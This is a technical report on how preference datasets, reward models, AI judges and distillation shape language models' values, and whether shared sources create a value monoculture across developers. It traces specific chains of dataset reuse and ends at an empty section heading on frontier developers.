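# Shared preference data, AI feedback and the risk of a value monoculture across AI developers

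## How language models acquire their values

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, by computing how probable every possible next piece is given the text so far and then drawing one. A model's developer is whoever trains it, which may be a company, a university group or an open-source team. People now ask these models questions that have no purely factual answer, such as whether to report a colleague, how to talk to a dying relative, or what a government should do about immigration. The models' answers favor some views over others because of how the models were trained.

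Training is expensive, so developers reuse one another's materials. They adopt existing collections of judged answers, borrow the models that do the judging, and train new models on text written by stronger ones. If many developers draw on the same few sources, their models might come to lean the same way on questions where people disagree, and might do so before anyone has checked whether they should. How likely this is depends first on how a model acquires its leanings.

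### From predicting text to answering questions

Training begins with pretraining. The developer takes an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) well. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a question about the capital of France. A base model may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany, since the first question could easily be the start of a quiz.

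A base model is trained on text that includes sermons, party manifestos, advice columns and forum arguments, and it can continue any of them in the same style and from the same viewpoint. It would be odd to say that it holds one view on immigration. But some continuations are more probable than others, either because one kind of text is more common on the web or because of how the developer filtered the data. Every later stage of training adjusts those probabilities.

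Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains the base model to answer requests. The developer collects example requests with good answers and continues next-token training on them, usually computing the loss only on the answers so that the model learns to write those. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model whose training recipe later ones build on, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million. Much of what the model learns here is format and basic skill. But an example answer about whether to lend money to a brother has to make a recommendation or deliberately avoid one, and the model learns to imitate that too.

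### Learning from comparisons

Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate one answer per request. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. The rationale is that people find it much easier to spot the better of two answers than to write a good one. The comparisons are stored in a preference dataset, which contains prompts, two or more answers to each, and a mark showing which answer a judge thought was better.

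Suppose a woman asks what to do about her father, who is 81, lives alone, has fallen twice since Christmas and refuses to discuss moving. Answer A says the decision is his as long as he understands the risk, and suggests grab rails, an alarm he can wear and a frank talk about what he dreads about moving. Answer B says a third fall could end the independence he is trying to protect, and suggests bringing in his doctor and her brothers now, visiting two care homes together and pressing him for a date. Both answers are well informed, kind and practical, but A puts the father's freedom to choose first, while B prioritizes his safety.

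An annotator told to pick the more helpful of two answers still has to decide which one that is. The dataset then contains the prompt, both answers and the annotator's choice, but usually not the reason for it. Some forms let annotators rate how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this rating to better or worse before training. The preferred answer may also be wrong, since, as Lambert points out, it is often just better than the other answer shown.

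A reward model turns many such marks into something more general. It is a model trained on preference data to give any answer a score, which then guides further training. Developers usually build it from a language model, often the instruction-tuned one, by fitting it with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The link between scores and marks is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

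$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them. If A scores one point above B, the probability that A is preferred is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of three points gives about 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the preferences recorded in the dataset. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the preferred answer, which is 0.31 if the model ranks the pair correctly by one point and 1.31 if it ranks the pair wrongly by one point.

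On questions of value, this way of scoring cannot distinguish a lasting disagreement between two groups from a mild preference that everyone shares. A one-point gap results if 73 people out of 100 would always choose A and the other 27 would always choose B, but also if each person would choose A about 73 times in 100.

Once the reward model is ready, the developer has the language model answer new prompts, uses the reward model to score the answers, and adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the model as it was before DPO as the baseline. The pairs that the model still ranks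 wrongly change it most. DPO also uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with an implicit score for each answer based on how much more probable the model now makes it than it did at the start, on a logarithmic scale.

### Why the starting point matters

A reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. If a developer trains a language model to maximise the score and nothing else, the model drifts into text that scores well and reads badly, with repetition, stray characters or sudden changes of language. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

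$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score $r$ of the model's answers $y$ to prompts $x$. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the instruction-tuned one, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, with zero meaning they are the same. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the starting model.

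This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's new probability is the probability the starting model gave it, multiplied by a factor that grows with the score and rescaled by $Z(x)$ so that all the probabilities sum to one. An answer to which the starting model gave zero probability stays at zero, however high its score.

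In a simplified version of the father's case, A and B are the only possible answers, and two developers use the same reward model, which scores A one point higher than B. The first developer's starting model gives answer A 10% of the time, and the second's gives it 50%.

| Chance of answer A at the start | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 94% |
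| 50% | 73% | 99% |

With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of A by about 2.7 in both models. Both become more likely to give A, but the gap between them grows from 40 percentage points to 50. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the odds by about 148, and the gap shrinks to five points. A shared reward model therefore pushes every model that uses it in the same direction, but whether the models end up close together depends on how strongly developers let it influence them. Training can also turn a majority view among annotators into almost the only answer a model gives. By the Bradley–Terry formula, judges would prefer A 73% of the time, but the trained model in the last cell of the table gives it 99% of the time.

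Real training only approximates this solution, because there are countless possible answers and the model learns from samples of them. Experiments are needed to determine how much each stage affects the result in practice. The reward model is also built from a language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the origin of the reward model's scores in the base model as well as in the annotators' judgments.

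Since 2022, developers have moved to many rounds of these stages and added reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and code. The reward in these tasks comes from the check rather than from anyone's preference, so it is less obvious how a model would pick up a view about fathers and care homes from them.

### Models as judges and teachers

People used to provide the labels in preference datasets and the example answers for instruction tuning, but models now generate much of both.

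AI feedback means judgments of answers made by a language model instead of a human annotator. In the father's case, the developer would send the daughter's question and both answers to a strong model, ask which is better, and record the reply as the mark. Price explains a good deal of the appeal. Lambert estimates that a human judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a model costs less than a cent. He also offers a rule of thumb that human judgments are noisy but not very biased, while a model's are consistent and biased. Consistent bias is worrying on questions of value. A judge model consulted a hundred times will tend to err in the same direction each time, so the data won't show the disagreement that a hundred annotators with different upbringings might produce.

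A developer can steer the judge model with written principles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described this method in 2022 as constitutional AI. The judge receives a principle and two answers, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude uses the company's current constitution, a long statement of how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, to write responses and to rank possible responses, and that these responses and rankings can be used to train later versions of Claude.

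Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A university group might send 50,000 everyday questions to a commercial model and use the answers as instruction-tuning examples for its own. If the teacher's answers usually favour letting elderly parents stay at home, the student's training examples will too, even though nobody in the group decided they should. In stricter forms of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, or writes the answer itself while the teacher grades each token. Large developers have adopted this last method to merge several specialised models into one (Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had nine such teachers). The teachers in these mergers are often the developer's own models, in which case this step transfers nothing directly from one developer to another.

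A teacher model writes text, while a judge model evaluates text that other models may have written. One dataset can easily contain the work of both, with answers from several models and evaluations from another.

### What it means for a model to have values

Developers often use the word "values" to describe what they are aiming for in a model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) defines good values as genuine care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than as a fixed set of correct values. It also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to the document. Aims of this kind are a poor guide to whether two developers' models are alike, since two companies could publish nearly identical aims and train quite different models, or publish different aims and train similar ones.

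Researchers who examine trained models tend to use "values" to mean something in the model itself. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's values as the latent and stable preference structure that its subjective judgments reflect across many contexts. "Latent" means that researchers have to infer the structure from behaviour because they can't observe it directly. Since a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, the paper describes its values as a spread of responses rather than a single point.

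In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measure a model's values by the stances it takes in its answers. They separate value-laden prompts, which call for a judgment ("Should a country stop immigration?"), from factual ones ("What is the current immigration rate?"). For each value-laden prompt, they collect five answers and have another model estimate the probability that each answer supports, opposes or is neutral on the topic. They then average these estimates over all the prompts on that topic. A model's value on immigration is therefore three numbers that add up to one, such as 0.5 for support, 0.4 for neutral and 0.1 for oppose.

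These numbers do not show whether a model has convictions in the sense that a person does, but comparing developers only requires measuring their models in the same way. From here on, this report therefore uses "value profile" to mean what a model tends to favour when considerations conflict, as measured by a stated test.

The definition includes the test because one model can have different profiles on different tests. *STONIC*, a method for profiling models (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), therefore separates several kinds of evidence. A model can rate an answer that it sees alone, choose between two answers, or write its own. In the father's case, it might rate A and B equally high when it sees each separately, but choose B when it must pick one. If it writes its own answer, it might write mostly about finding out why he keeps falling. An average of the three results would not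 describe any of these behaviours. Because a model may favour whichever answer comes first, *STONIC* presents every pair in both orders and counts a choice as stable only if the model picks the same answer both times.

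## What a value monoculture is, and the argument against one

A value monoculture exists when different developers' models have much the same values because they draw on common sources. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of a single crop variety. Computer security researchers applied the term to networks of identical machines, and it later spread to hiring and lending, where many firms may rely on the same software. Most of the theory concerns hiring and lending decisions rather than values.

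### Many deciders, one tool

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that a shared tool works well until conditions change, then fails everywhere at once. The paper shows that sharing a tool can do harm even without such a change, and even if the tool is better than anything its users had before.

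In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or use a vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard description of error-prone rankings, every pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less probable by a fixed factor. If that factor is 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. A firm's average gain then depends on both firms' choices:

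| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm gains more with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each then gets 6.18, less than the 6.21 it would have got if neither had adopted it.

The trouble lies with whichever firm picks second. On a shared list it has to take the runner-up, whereas an independent list gives it a fresh judgement of who is best. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if the two rankings are equally accurate, the second firm's average gain from an independent one is

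$$\mathbb{E}\,[(\pi_1 - \pi_2)\cdot \mathbf{1}(\pi_1 \neq \sigma_1)]$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the values of the top two candidates on the firm's list, $\sigma_1$ is the value of the top candidate on its rival's, and the last factor is 1 if the two lists have different people at the top and 0 otherwise. Independence therefore helps a firm if, when the lists disagree about who is best, a list's first choice is still better on average than its second. The algorithm's extra accuracy can make up for losing this benefit, but a firm that adopts the algorithm also takes better candidates away from its rival, and the firm doesn't consider that harm when it decides.

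The losses may be small. The firms lose about half a percent in the example above and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. Sharing a ranking has no effect of its own under Plackett–Luce, another standard ranking model, and with some patterns of error a shared ranking beats an equally accurate independent one. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

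The theorem doesn't apply directly to values, because the firms in it compete for the same people, whereas one developer can adopt a set of values without preventing others from adopting it too. But the incentives are similar. Each developer may have good reason to use the best available dataset or judge model, while the loss of independent judgement is spread over everyone. A separate argument is needed to establish whether that loss matters for values.

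### Shared parts and shared outcomes

Developers seldom release identical models, but they often build different models from the same parts. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) extended the idea of algorithmic monoculture to such cases. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that systems with common components, such as training data, are more likely to all fail the same people. Their measure of this is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. If two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, both would be expected to wrongly reject the same 1% of applicants. If the actual figure is 4%, the measure is 4.

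To test whether sharing training data leads models to fail on the same people, they trained models on German credit records and US census records. In one condition all the models learned from the same sample of people, and in the other each had its own sample from the same population. The models that shared a sample usually had more failures in common. Error rates were nearly identical in the two conditions, so anyone looking only at accuracy would have missed the difference.

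Sharing a model gave mixed results. On photographs of celebrities, systems built on CLIP, a large vision model, had fewer failures in common than systems trained from scratch, contrary to the prediction. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the systems from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. On text, the results depended on how the shared model was adapted. Systems that kept it frozen and trained only a small classifier on top had the most failures in common. But a method that left 99.92% of the shared parameters unchanged led to about as many shared failures as one that retrained them all. The number of parameters that systems share is therefore a poor predictor of how similar their failures will be.

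Drawing on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, Bommasani and colleagues also argue that common failures are worse than scattered ones, because someone rejected by every employer can no longer take part in society as an equal, while someone rejected by one still has other options. Shared values in language models create a milder version of this problem. A daughter who doubts one model's advice about her father can ask another company's model, but the second opinion is much less useful if the same training data makes both models lean the same way.

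### What does not count as a value monoculture

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) defines generative monoculture as a model's output being less varied, in some chosen respect, than the human-written data it learned from. Wu and colleagues compared human and model reviews of 742 books. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average sentiment of a book's human reviews ranged from wholly negative to wholly positive, while one model's averages were mostly above 0.85. Generative monoculture is measured against a model's source data, whereas a value monoculture is a similarity between developers. If one company's model praised every book and another's panned every book, both would be narrow but they would not be alike. Narrowing can also be useful, as when the models in the study wrote correct and efficient code more consistently than people did.

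Models can also share a style without sharing values. Two models can both open with sympathy and close with a bulleted list, though one tells a daughter to respect her father's wishes and the other tells her to book a care home visit. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) separates variation in wording from variation in meaning, and variation within one model from variation across models. The Artificial Hivemind study found similarity across models, with separately trained models giving similar answers to open-ended requests, but two models can have the same idea for a poem without having the same values.

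Developers can also arrive at similar values independently. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces*, argues that customers and regulators will probably shape AI values more than developers' own values do, and this could lead companies that share no data to build similar models. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) describes another way this can happen, in which models match one another's choices because they have an incentive to coordinate.

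Some agreement between models is also to be expected from the questions alone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much an estimate of monoculture depends on the baseline. If two models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. Now suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the others right. Each is still right 80% of the time overall, and neither has influenced the other, but they now match on 76% of questions.

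Jo and colleagues applied this correction to exam-style data used in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a large study of shared errors. The apparent excess agreement shrank sharply and in some cases became slightly negative. But the corrected figures could mislead too. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation among them looked like noise, because the sample contained no other models to show which questions were hard only for OpenAI's. The correlation emerged as they added more varied models.

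A moral dilemma on which nearly everyone agrees is the equivalent of an easy question. If every model advises returning a lost wallet, that isn't evidence of a monoculture. A useful test needs questions that divide people and enough different models to show what disagreement would look like.

Finally, a value monoculture across developers differs from one model's failure to serve users with different values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers to everyday requests. People within each country varied widely, but in English all 21 models leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers over traditional ones or ones that stress security. The models' answers fitted only 41% of people's preferences. A company with no competitors could fail its users in this way. *Growth First,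 Care Second?* (2026) discusses a related concern, "value homogenization", in which models may reinforce dominant values and push others aside. Conversely, models that all adapted to each user in the same way might serve a varied public well and still share a value profile, since each would favour the user's view whenever considerations conflicted.

### Hard cases

Two developers may train models on the same dataset and still produce models with different values. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data but on different base models. When asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom". These models share preference data but differ in their values, so they are not a value monoculture.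 They may still be partway to one, since the gap narrowed during training when Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of models on identical data.

If two developers share nothing and their models still agree, that isn't a value monoculture either. The "because" in the definition means that the models would have differed more if their sources had been separate. The cause of the agreement affects how much it is worth as evidence. Two witnesses who independently tell the same story support it better than two newspapers that copied it from one witness. The cause also affects the remedy, because new preference data won't make models differ if market pressure made them alike. In practice, hardly any two developers share nothing, since they all train on much of the same web text. Similarity that comes from that text does fall under the definition, but it would be a mistake to blame it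 on shared feedback.

The hardest case is a shared dataset whose annotators disagree. Ordinary preference training can turn a split vote into almost a single answer, as in the father's case, and it would push both developers' models towards that answer despite the variety in the data. A developer could also keep track of who preferred what and train different models for different groups, so the same dataset can produce models that are alike or models that differ.

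The annotators may also never get the chance to disagree. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when they drew four answers from a model in the usual way, an average of only 15% of the sets across models contained a traditional answer. Annotators shown the other sets cannot express a preference for one. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They used this method to build an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons.

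### The argument in six premises

The case against a value monoculture can be set out in six premises, each with an obvious objection.

1. Developers draw on the same feedback sources. The chief objection is that companies disclose so little about how they build their systems that, as Bommasani and colleagues note of algorithmic systems generally, outsiders can hardly identify the shared components.
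2. Those sources shape the values of the models trained on them. Against this, the findings of Christian and colleagues suggest that the base model sets many of the leanings before any feedback arrives.
3. The values of different developers' models therefore grow alike. However, Anthropic found in 2025 that on dilemmas where leading models disagree, some values still differ clearly by developer.
4. A community that agrees before testing the alternatives settles on a worse one more often. The support comes largely from idealised models of scientists, such as Kevin Zollman's, and the effect may not survive in realistic conditions.
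5. Values are something a community can be wrong about and learn about. Many philosophers would reply that there is no fact about which values are best, and so nothing to discover.
6. The agreement would be costly to undo. Yet developers replace their models often, and could simply train the next one differently.

If all six hold, shared feedback makes developers more likely to settle on worse values than they could have found, and to keep them.

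Different authors have argued for parts of this. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) applies the fourth premise to communities of AI models, arguing that groups with uniform methods can become stuck on a poor approach before rival hypotheses have been fairly tested. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* comes closest to the practical conclusion, arguing that each leading lab should build many kinds of AI on many different constitutions, partly to avoid value lock-in, where a set of values becomes very hard to change. However, it addresses a lab's reliance on one set of principles rather than several labs' reliance on one pool of feedback.

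The fifth premise may not require a full theory of moral truth. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model values by how well they fit a changing environment. People do worse the further their values are from those favored by current conditions, so a whole population can be mistaken in a practical sense. They don't claim that the favored values are morally right, and someone who resists an unjust society might do badly in their model.

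Their model also bears on the sixth premise. In it, each person has an AI assistant that learns the person's values gradually and pulls them back towards values they used to hold. People keep trusting an assistant that agrees with them, even when neither has kept up with changes in the world. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* instead describes obstacles to change within the companies. A developer that wants to change its model's principles may have to rebuild agreement among many teams, adapt its training pipeline and give up a design it has already tested at very large scale.

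The fourth premise also doesn't follow from the third. Models can grow more alike for years and still differ enough for people to compare the alternatives, so growing similarity doesn't by itself show that anyone has stopped testing. The community in the fourth premise consists of people who weigh evidence and change their minds, whereas a model's values change mainly when its developer retrains it.

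## Which datasets, reward models and teachers developers share

The first premise is that developers draw on the same feedback sources. Readers can check this for open developers, who publish their data and methods. Frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, publish much less, and the evidence about them is mostly indirect.

### Open preference data since 2022

People judged the answers in the earliest general-purpose preference datasets. In April 2022, Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a set of conversations in which crowdworkers chose the better of two answers from an early Claude model. OpenAssistant, released a year later, used volunteers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, rate both datasets as low in quality because the answers came from a few weak models or the organisers did little to check the judges' work.

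In October 2023 a team centred on Tsinghua University published *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a preference dataset rated by GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, instead of by people. It has 63,967 prompts, each answered by four models from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written standard for each score. The scores yield 340,025 comparison pairs, almost three times as many as the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 also judged the answers in Nectar, which came out a month later.

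According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 as a judge tends to favor its own answers and those of models trained to answer like it, and OpenAI's terms of service restrict some commercial uses of its judgments. These restrictions give companies a reason to avoid some of the most popular open data. Nvidia, where Wang and colleagues work, has kept paying people to judge answers instead. For HelpSteer3, the latest dataset in its series, more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared answers. Other developers still train on this data. *RRC* (2026), an August paper on reward models, for example, uses its roughly 40,500 pairs.

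Nvidia's process can remove disagreements about values from the data used to train reward models. Three to five annotators rate each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The team keeps the three ratings that are closest together, and drops the pair if even those differ by more than two points, since the task may have been too subjective or an annotator may have missed something. Suppose that in the father's case, three annotators favour his freedom and rate the pair −2, while two favour his safety and rate it 2. The team discards the two dissenting ratings, and the pair enters the dataset as if everyone had agreed. If only two annotators had favoured his freedom and one his safety, the team would have dropped the pair.

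By 2024, developers were making new collections largely by merging old ones. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, pooled open datasets because open-source teams usually can't afford fresh human feedback. Other developers call the eight-source version of their mixture Preference 700K. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, selected about 80,000 pairs from 378,000 public ones. A year later, in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, much the same team (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources into a dataset called SynPref-40M. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, combined five popular datasets into one called UltraMix.

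| Collection | Released | Pairs | Who or what judged | Where it went next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness part) | April 2022 | 118,263 | People | Preference 700K |
| OpenAssistant | April 2023 | 17,966 | People | Neither Preference 700K nor Skywork-Reward |
| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | 340,025 | GPT-4 | Preference 700K, UltraMix |
| HelpSteer | November 2023 | 37,131 | People | Preference 700K, UltraMix |
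| Preference 700K | 2024 | About 700,000 | Mostly GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | SynPref-40M |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | About 10,000 | People | Skywork-Reward |
| Skywork-Reward | October 2024 | 81,973 | Mostly a reward model, ArmoRM | SynPref-40M |
| HelpSteer3 | March 2025 | 40,476 | People | Reward models in *RRC* |
| SynPref-40M | 2025 | 40 million | People, reward models and language models | Skywork-Reward-V2 models |

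The table understates the sharing because datasets with different judges often take their prompts from the same source. ShareGPT, a set of conversations with ChatGPT that users volunteered before April 2023, supplied about 20,000 of UltraFeedback's prompts, most of HelpSteer2's, and the coding and non-English prompts in HelpSteer3. Preference training can teach a model to weigh a father's freedom against his safety only if some prompt raises the issue, and for many open models the same early ChatGPT users determined which issues came up.

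### From GPT-4's scores to a 2026 model

One chain of reuse leads from GPT-4's 2023 scores in the UltraFeedback dataset to a model that Amazon researchers described in September 2026. UltraFeedback makes up more than 40% of the Preference 700K mixture, by the counts in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025). Dong and colleagues trained a reward model, FsfairX, on Preference 700K. An overlapping team then built ArmoRM, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), by keeping the body of FsfairX and adding a new final layer that scores an answer on 19 separate qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. The team used UltraFeedback again as the reference data for adjusting ArmoRM's scores.

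Developers soon used ArmoRM itself as a judge. *SimPO* (2024) used Google's Gemma 2 to write up to five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, used ArmoRM to judge them, and trained Gemma on the judgments. In September 2024, the resulting model ranked highest among models with under 10 billion parameters on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on competing answers.

Skywork-Reward depends more heavily on ArmoRM, which supplied the judgments for 59,539 (73%) of Skywork-Reward's 81,973 pairs. The pairs ArmoRM judged come from Magpie, a family of datasets for which Meta's Llama models wrote both the questions and the answers. ArmoRM scored five answers to each question. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Liu and colleagues then used the same scores to choose which pairs to keep.

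They noticed that ArmoRM often scored answers from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones. They attributed this to bias in the reward model and subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores. They could spot that bias because they already had a view about which models were better. If ArmoRM favoured one side of the father's case, a ranking of models by quality would not reveal it.

In 2025 the Skywork team used this collection as the seed for SynPref-40M and added Preference 700K at the next stage. UltraFeedback was therefore included twice, directly and through ArmoRM. The team trained reward models on the resulting data, including one with 8 billion parameters built on Alibaba's Qwen3. Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon used that reward model to score answers in the last stage of training their own model (*Rufus-Air*, 2026). The prompts for that stage came from the four-year-old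 HH-RLHF dataset, but the Amazon team didn't use its human judgments. The stage raised the model's score on a creative-writing test from 38.6 to 53.0, so the borrowed reward model changed how the finished model writes.

It is much less clear how much of GPT-4's original preferences reached Amazon's model. Half of the Magpie pairs in Skywork-Reward are about mathematics, and fewer than 8% are requests for advice. For SynPref-40M, human annotators rechecked some of the seed pairs, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba helped to write guidelines for judging individual pairs. The project labelled only 6% of the pairs as highly controversial. Through this chain, GPT-4's judgments could have influenced Amazon's model on a question like the father's, but the influence may have been very small.

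Reward models also resemble one another because their developers compete on the same tests. The best-known test, RewardBench, listed 166 reward models by 2025. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or very similar training data. The test may have contributed to this similarity. Wang and colleagues point out that it favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments, because GPT-4 had determined the correct answers to some of the harder prompts.

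Cleaning the data can have the same effect. Djuhera and colleagues used the reward model FsfairX to check the pairs in five open datasets. In the four that weren't purely about code, its scores matched the recorded preference only 70 to 80% of the time. They built UltraMix partly by removing pairs that didn't match. FsfairX's training mixture included UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, two of the datasets it was used to check, although they describe it as an independent check. A brief comparison with a second reward model led to similar conclusions, so the overlap may not have affected those conclusions much. UltraMix was 30% smaller than the best of the five datasets and gave better results on key benchmarks. A developer would therefore have good reason to use it, and would then be training on preferences that matched FsfairX's scores.

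### What the ancestry of 430 datasets looks like

A single chain could be an exception. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) is a wider survey that started with 83 instruction-tuning and reasoning datasets, chosen for their downloads, likes and citations. AI agents read each dataset's documentation to find the datasets it drew on, then repeated the process for those. This led to 430 datasets and 971 links between them. The study covers post-training data in general, and preference datasets come into it mainly where later collections reused them.

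In the general domain, the number of new root sources (datasets with no identifiable dataset behind them) fell from 41 in 2024 to five in 2025. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of saturation, in which most of the broad data has been collected and effort is moving to specialised reasoning. Timing could explain part of the fall, because the graph includes a source only if it is popular or a popular dataset has already drawn on it, and sources from 2025 have had little time to meet either condition. But the number of intermediate mathematics datasets, which build on earlier ones, rose from 18 to 33 over the same period, so the method does pick up recent work.

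Other results in the study count against the premise that most open models got their instruction-tuning data from a handful of general collections. If they had, a few general datasets should have had a great many descendants. But FLAN, a collection of language tasks and the most reused general source, was a source for only seven other datasets, while a set of competition mathematics problems was a source for 19. General-purpose datasets also had shallow ancestry, averaging 1.05 steps compared with 2.92 in mathematics, and about two-thirds of them had no recorded ancestor.

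However, the graph leaves out the models that wrote or judged the data, so it does not show when datasets with separate ancestries share a teacher. Alpaca and a set of ShareGPT conversations were the next most reused general sources after FLAN. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a platform from the same laboratory for comparing training datasets, gives Alpaca as an example of distillation from proprietary models, and the answers in ShareGPT came from ChatGPT. Preference datasets can also share a judge. GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judged six of the ten collections in Dong and colleagues' fullest mixture, and those six supplied about two-thirds of the pairs. They would appear as separate sources on a map of datasets.

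Developers can also inherit material without knowing it. Caco-1.3M, a mathematics dataset, contains 38% of the questions in the Omni-MATH benchmark, although its makers never added the benchmark itself. The questions came from two other datasets they had reused. A slant in the answers could spread in the same way, and would be harder to detect than the questions, which Li and colleagues found by searching for exact copies. The agents could also find only documented links, and may have reported a few that don't exist, though human experts checked the doubtful ones.

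The teachers have become more varied since GPT-4's early dominance. Amazon's Rufus-Air began with instruction tuning on 9 million examples from 17 public datasets, with no new human annotation. Chang and colleagues trace parts of this material to models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Mistral and OpenAI, among others. General chat made up only 18% of the examples, and most of the rest taught tool use, science, mathematics and code. Using several teachers should make a model less dependent on any one company's leanings, provided the teachers differ. But it doesn't make developers' models differ from one another if they all train on the same blend.

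Some open developers choose their own principles for their models' values. The Swiss project behind Apertus, for example, wrote a charter for its models. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a final training stage in which a judge model reads the charter and an answer to a value-laden safety prompt, then comments on how the answer could follow the charter better. Only the smaller of the two Apertus 1.5 models went through this stage, because in early trials it had made the larger model worse at mathematics. Earlier preference training had already raised the larger model's score for following the charter by 21 points. A charter like this gives a developer a separate source of principles, but a judge model still has to interpret them, and other developers may use the same judge model.

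### What is known about frontier developers

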